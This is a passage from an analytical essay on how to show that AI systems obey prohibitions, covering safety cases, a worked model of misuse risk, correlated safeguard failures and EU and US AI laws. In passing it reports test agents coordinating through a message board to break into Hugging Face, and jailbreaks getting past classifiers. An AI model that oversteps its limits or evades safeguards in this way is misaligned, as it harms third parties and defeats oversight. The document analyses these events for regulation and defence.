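Ten published incidents could reflect 40 real ones if people detect half of all violations and disclose half of those. If they detect only one in 100 and still disclose half of those, the same ten incidents would reflect 2,000. Nobody knows the detection or disclosure rate for any AI company.

Detection is probably worst for the violations that matter most, such as giving advice on a pathogen. A break-in has a victim and often leaves traces in access logs, and in the Hugging Face case the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Advice on a pathogen leaves only a conversation, and if the classifier that should have blocked the answer classified it as harmless, a monitoring system trained on similar examples may well do the same. The absence of published cases in which a chatbot helped someone build a biological weapon suggests that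 few such attacks have been completed, but it does not show that chatbots have rarely given prohibited advice.

The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks for violations. Anthropic appears often in these records partly because it monitors its users and publishes what it finds. A competitor with weaker safeguards and no monitoring might have nothing to report.

Companies and researchers also have reasons to stay silent. Ma reports that after the Fable 5 suspension, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned on X that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once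 they know about it. Their article appeared in August, about a month after Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The public knows of most of these AI incidents because a company or a victim chose to disclose them. Drug manufacturers and reactor operators, by contrast, must report serious problems to their regulators by fixed deadlines. New AI laws are beginning to impose similar duties.

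## Safety cases and laws as tests of sufficient evidence

Red-teaming hours, a classifier's miss rate and a list of incidents measure different things, and a regulator must still decide whether they together show compliance. In several safety-critical industries, the operator has to combine such evidence into a safety case, an argument that the system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's standard, which requires this argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

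A safety case starts with one claim about the system. The developer divides it into sub-claims, then divides those, until each is small enough to support with a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. The developer also writes down the assumptions. A critic can then challenge a particular sub-claim, roughly as demonstrable compliance requires, instead of arguing about whether the system is "safe" in general.

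A safety case can succeed without showing that a system is perfectly safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as arguing that a system is "acceptably safe", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide what level of risk is acceptable before a safety case can succeed or fail.

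### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments an AI developer could use into four kinds. They expect developers to move from the first kind towards the last as systems become more capable.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | Fine-tuning or new tools may bring out abilities that the tests missed |
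| Control | The system could not cause the harm given the measures around it | Attackers may find a strategy that the red team did not |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | Rare inputs, or conditions that differ from the tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers vouch for the system | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model was evidence for an inability argument, and Anthropic's classifiers support a control argument. A claim that the model itself obeys a prohibition is a trustworthiness argument, and Clymer and colleagues give resistance to jailbreaks as an example. They think two of the main ways to make such an argument will probably require fundamental research advances, and Russell would agree. But a developer who can make a good control argument for a hosted system doesn't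 need a trustworthiness argument.

Their procedure has six steps. The developer describes the whole system and its proposed use, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally assesses the risk from the parts acting together. The last step is easy to neglect, but an assessor who examined each of OpenAI's test agents only separately would have missed the message board through which hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

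Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They also recommend that regulators hear a "risk case" from people arguing that the system is dangerous. That seems wise, since the developer chooses which evidence goes into its own safety case.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

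Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control argument for a hypothetical company. Its assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the company cannot argue inability. The top claim is that the guarded assistant does not add more than a threshold $T$ of expected harm, such as deaths per year. Three sub-claims support it:

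- The only way the assistant could add that much risk is by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
- While the safeguards operate and the company follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below $T$.
- The safeguards stay in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

To support the second sub-claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the unguarded model's. For each red-team member, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

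Constant account bans would interrupt this work, so the company instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. It bases the penalty on a separate exercise in which other people try to get new accounts despite identity checks. This is a good way to account for bans, which ordinary red-team exercises often leave out.

The company then has to turn hours into risk. Let $a$ be the number of serious attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time $t$ on it, and $f(t)$ the distribution of how long people persist. The yearly risk is

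$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The "uplift" is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without the assistant. Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying attackers. If someone makes $Q$ requests a day and spends an extra $E(r)$ days getting $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

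The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people will have given up by then.

For illustration, suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 10% chance of success if they persist for a certain number of days, and no chance if they stop sooner.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | 0.01 |
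| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Guarded assistant | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years, while the unguarded assistant adds about one every two years. But if 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days, the guarded assistant adds one attack every 11 years. A red team can measure the 60 days of delay, but nobody has a sample of would-be mass murderers from which to measure persistence.

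A universal jailbreak would also change the calculation, because the attacker has to find it only once. The one serious attack on Anthropic's latest classifiers took 30 hours to develop, or about four working days. If an attacker needs 30 days with an unguarded assistant, raising that to 34 would deter few attackers. This comparison is rough, because the attack did not work on every question. With a universal jailbreak, the estimate depends on how quickly the company discovers and blocks it.

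Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, with permission to look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on the black market. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed $T$, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts take a long time, so a month is fast enough. However, they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, and news of an easy route could well attract more.

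The argument works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open question, and an agent that can break into a computer in minutes is one of them. Someone could prepare a safety case for a prohibition on hacking, but it couldn't rely on having a month to respond.

They call their risk calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious. The finished case relies at least partly on expert judgement at seven points. A regulator can question each judgement separately, which is an improvement on a company's assurance that its testing was extensive. But if the experts share a mistaken picture of the attacker, several of these judgements will be wrong at once.

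The top claim also fits a behavioural prohibition poorly, because it concerns added harm instead of obedience. An assistant could give prohibited weapons advice every week and still satisfy the claim if the advice made little difference to anyone's chances of causing harm. A regulator who wanted to enforce the prohibition could use only the first half of the method. The claim would then be that a team with stated skills and resources needs at least a certain number of days to get a certain number of detailed answers. This avoids guessing how many attackers there are or how patient they are.

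Neither version would work for an open-weight model, because the third sub-claim requires that nobody outside the company is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Members of the public have been removing safeguards from open-weight models since 2023.

### Three safeguards that each miss one attack in 100

Many safety cases will depend on several safeguards working together, and the arithmetic at this point is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a developer has three safeguards, tests each on the same large collection of attacks, and finds that each misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

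$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. The three test results don't justify this multiplication. The correct formula is

$$P(A \cap B \cap C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \cap B)$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the events that an attack gets past the first, second and third safeguards. $P(B \mid A)$ is the second safeguard's miss rate on attacks that have already beaten the first. Those are likely to be the best-disguised attacks in the collection, so the rate may be far above 1%.

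| How the misses overlap | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of each safeguard's misses are attacks that beat all three, and the rest are independent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, and 80% of those beat the third | 1 in 250 |
| The same attacks beat all three | 1 in 100 |

Each safeguard is equally good in every row, but the answers differ by a factor of 10,000. The difference comes from common-cause failure, which also makes a reactor's backup pumps less useful than they look.

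A developer could measure the overlap instead of assuming there is none, but that takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that the third safeguard misses no more than about 1% of the attacks that reach it takes 300 attacks that have beaten the first two and been stopped by the third. If the first two are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets that far, so the developer has to start with three million attacks. Testing the whole system directly would take the same number. Dividing the system into layers therefore reduces the amount of testing only if the developer has some other reason to believe that the layers fail independently.

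The best reason to think that safeguards fail independently would be that they work in different ways. A third classifier that reads the same text as the first two may miss the same disguises. An identity check fails when somebody borrows a passport, which has little to do with how well they phrase a question. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier follows similar reasoning, and the company at least measured how closely the two sets of scores were related. Even so, a failure rate of one in a million would describe only the attacks in the developer's collection, and an attacker who finds an attack that works can keep using it.

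The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has a finished product to test. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue, when there is no finished product. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could adapt their framework to such decisions. The developer would probably have to base its inability argument on the latest saved version of the model, and its control argument on the security of the computers that train it. The proposal is attractive after the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during internal testing, because a safety case that OpenAI had to present only before release would have come too late.

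### Outcome, purpose or reasonable safeguards

Legislators also have to decide how much evidence is enough, and they can do so without requiring a safety case. A law can prohibit an outcome, in which case good intentions are no defence. It can also prohibit acting for a certain purpose, or require reasonable precautions against an outcome rather than a guarantee that it never happens.

The EU's AI Act uses all of these approaches. Its first bans began to apply in February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them, and most are use restrictions. For example, employers may not use AI to detect their workers' emotions from webcams, and police may not scan faces in public in real time except in cases such as a terrorist threat. An employer who breaks the first rule can't defend itself by showing that the software is accurate.

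The ban on manipulation comes closer to governing a system's behaviour. It covers certain techniques used with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company can therefore break the rule through its system's effect on people, even if it did not intend to distort their behaviour. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados (2025) separates objective from effect in its chart of the Commission's guidelines.

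The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, followed an outcry over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had made sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. In European law, they come closest to the prohibitions Russell wants because they cover general-purpose systems that produce forbidden output when a user asks for it.

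The legal tests depend on who is responsible:

| Who | What is prohibited | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| A provider whose system is meant to make the material | Putting the system on the market or into service | Purpose |
| A provider of any other system | The same, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are not reasonable and adequate | Reasonable safeguards |
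| A deployer, meaning a person or organisation using the system under its own authority | Using the system in order to make the material | Purpose |

A general-purpose image generator falls under the second row. Its provider breaks the law only if someone can reproduce a forbidden image "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards fall short of what the law calls reasonable and adequate, so one forbidden image does not prove a breach. The Irish law firm William Fry writes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the practical question is whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the provider can show it. The firm doubts that a provider could show this with only terms of use that forbid the material.

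Under the explanatory recitals of the European Union's law, measures are "adequate" if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking foreseeable attempts at evasion into account. The article itself says that the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, but neither passage gives a numerical threshold.

The first condition does not require a provider to use methods that nobody has invented. The second is stricter, because on a plain reading, a provider that uses the best available safeguards still fails if anyone can get past them with a well-known trick and produce the material. Russell would welcome the word "demonstrably", though the provider does not have to submit its demonstration to a regulator before release.

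A weapons prohibition in the same form would already distinguish between some language models. Anthropic would have a reasonable defence for Fable 5, since known tricks rarely work on it and the company repaired the reported bypass. DeepSeek would have a much weaker defence for its own service, where researchers found that a jailbreak copied from social media worked on every dangerous request they tried.

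The law is harder to apply to open-weight models, because it is unclear whether fine-tuning that takes five minutes and costs less than a dollar is a "significant technical modification". If significance depends on effort, it probably is not, and the publisher of an image model may be liable when users can remove its safeguards that easily. If any change to the weights is significant, the publisher is not liable. The recitals also allow regulators to consider how a provider distributes its system, including open-source releases, when they decide what corrective measures are reasonable. A publisher cannot recall downloaded copies, so the law seems to excuse it for failing to correct them, but perhaps not for releasing them with weak safeguards.

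Testing whether a system makes child sexual abuse material means trying to get it to do so, which could itself be a crime. According to the recitals, the ban does not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. Without that exception, honest developers would have trouble finding out whether they were complying.

Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*,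 which summarises a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act.

Those websites exist to make the forbidden material, so no statistics are needed to show that they fail the purpose test. The ban may have more effect on general-purpose products. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects it to make large companies think harder about protective measures. No court has yet decided how many successful evasions would make a safeguard inadequate.

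### Rules about what developers must do

The EU treats the most dangerous capabilities of language models differently. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted in 2025, covers risks such as chemical and biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, assesses its model against that level, and sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable should not release the model.

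This is close to a safety case, but the developer sets the standard it must meet. In nuclear power and medicine, the regulator has much more say in that standard. The AI Office can at least read the argument and object to it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly regulates what the largest developers disclose. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer does not automatically violate the Act if its model gives someone weapons advice.

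OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company combines the two sets of rules. It covers risks from released models and, in some cases, from models OpenAI uses internally that might evade human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said in its May announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. A regulator can hold a company to such a document, but the company would have fewer obligations if it promised less.

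Illinois also has an audit law. An audit can catch a developer that promised a month of red-teaming and did only a week. It is evidence that a model obeys a prohibition only if the auditor tests the system as well as reviewing the paperwork, and those tests have the same limits as anyone else's.

All of these rules set standards for the developer's conduct, which is the weakest meaning of compliance. They make the evidence easier for outsiders to obtain, and regulators may later use that evidence to set limits on the systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues recommended such a progression in 2024, from flexible guidelines to hard standards where appropriate.

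### Whether difficulty is an excuse

Campaigners want governments to go further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the scientists' statement before the Bletchley summit, met again in Beijing in March 2024. Participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Russell's research centre at Berkeley helped organise the call.

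Russell draws the strictest conclusion, that developers should not deploy systems they cannot show to be safe. The usual objection is that this rule would ban useful systems. Language models write software, help doctors and find security flaws before criminals do, but no developer can show that a model will always obey a weapons prohibition. Those who object think regulators should instead compare the risk of a system with the risk people would face without it.

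The events of June 2026 partly support the objection. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, network defenders lost a tool with strong safeguards, while other companies' models, some much easier to jailbreak, stayed on the market. A strict rule that governments apply to one product at a time may push users, including malicious ones, towards products with weaker safeguards.

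Supporters of red lines can reply that this is an argument for applying the rule to everyone. Under a uniform standard, the models that a stranger can jailbreak for less than $100 would have been withdrawn first. Supporters also have a good answer to the comparison with alternatives. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because attackers would use the other nine, yet the ten together account for all the added danger. Gradual increases cause a similar problem, since ten successive releases that each raise the yearly risk by only 5% raise it by 63% in total.

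The uplift calculation can support either side, depending on what "without the assistant" means. The uplift may be close to zero if only this company's assistant is removed, because rival products would still be available, but it may be large if all such assistants are removed. A regulator should fix the baseline before developers start calculating, or each developer will choose the baseline that suits it.

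Opponents of a strict rule also argue that a uniform standard needs international agreement, and that no agreement can remove open-weight models from computers that already hold them. A ban cannot undo those releases, but it could still prevent the release of the next, more capable model, and that release is what a regulator has to decide on.

How much users would lose under a strict rule also depends on what developers can do to satisfy it. A company that can't show that its model will obey a weapons prohibition could leave the relevant knowledge out of the training data, or sell a version that doesn't discuss virology. Most customers would hardly notice, though biologists and anyone hoping to use the model to develop vaccines would. This is a much smaller loss than the disappearance of language models. The loss would be greater for a hacking prohibition, because the forbidden skills overlap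 heavily with ordinary programming.

Russell's remark about the "difficulty of compliance" covers two situations that call for different answers. In the first, a moderately skilled person can make the system break the prohibition whenever they try. The developer may have done its best, but that does not justify letting it sell the product. The difficulty of making a safer medicine would not justify letting a drug company sell a poisonous one, and few people would defend an unsafe reactor on those grounds.

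In the other situation, capable attackers have tried hard and failed, but the developer cannot prove that nobody will ever succeed. The difficulty is demonstrating compliance, and the precedents are more favourable to the developer. American nuclear regulators accept mock attacks in place of proof, although they specify which attackers the operator must defeat.

Safeguards should have to withstand stronger attackers when the potential harm is worse. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation authorities already require. "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards may be a sensible standard for a chatbot that might defame someone, since the victim can sue and the company can correct the mistake. Nobody can undo the release of a pathogen, so a regulator could reasonably require safeguards against helping with one to withstand a far stronger attacker,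 and refuse permission if they can't.
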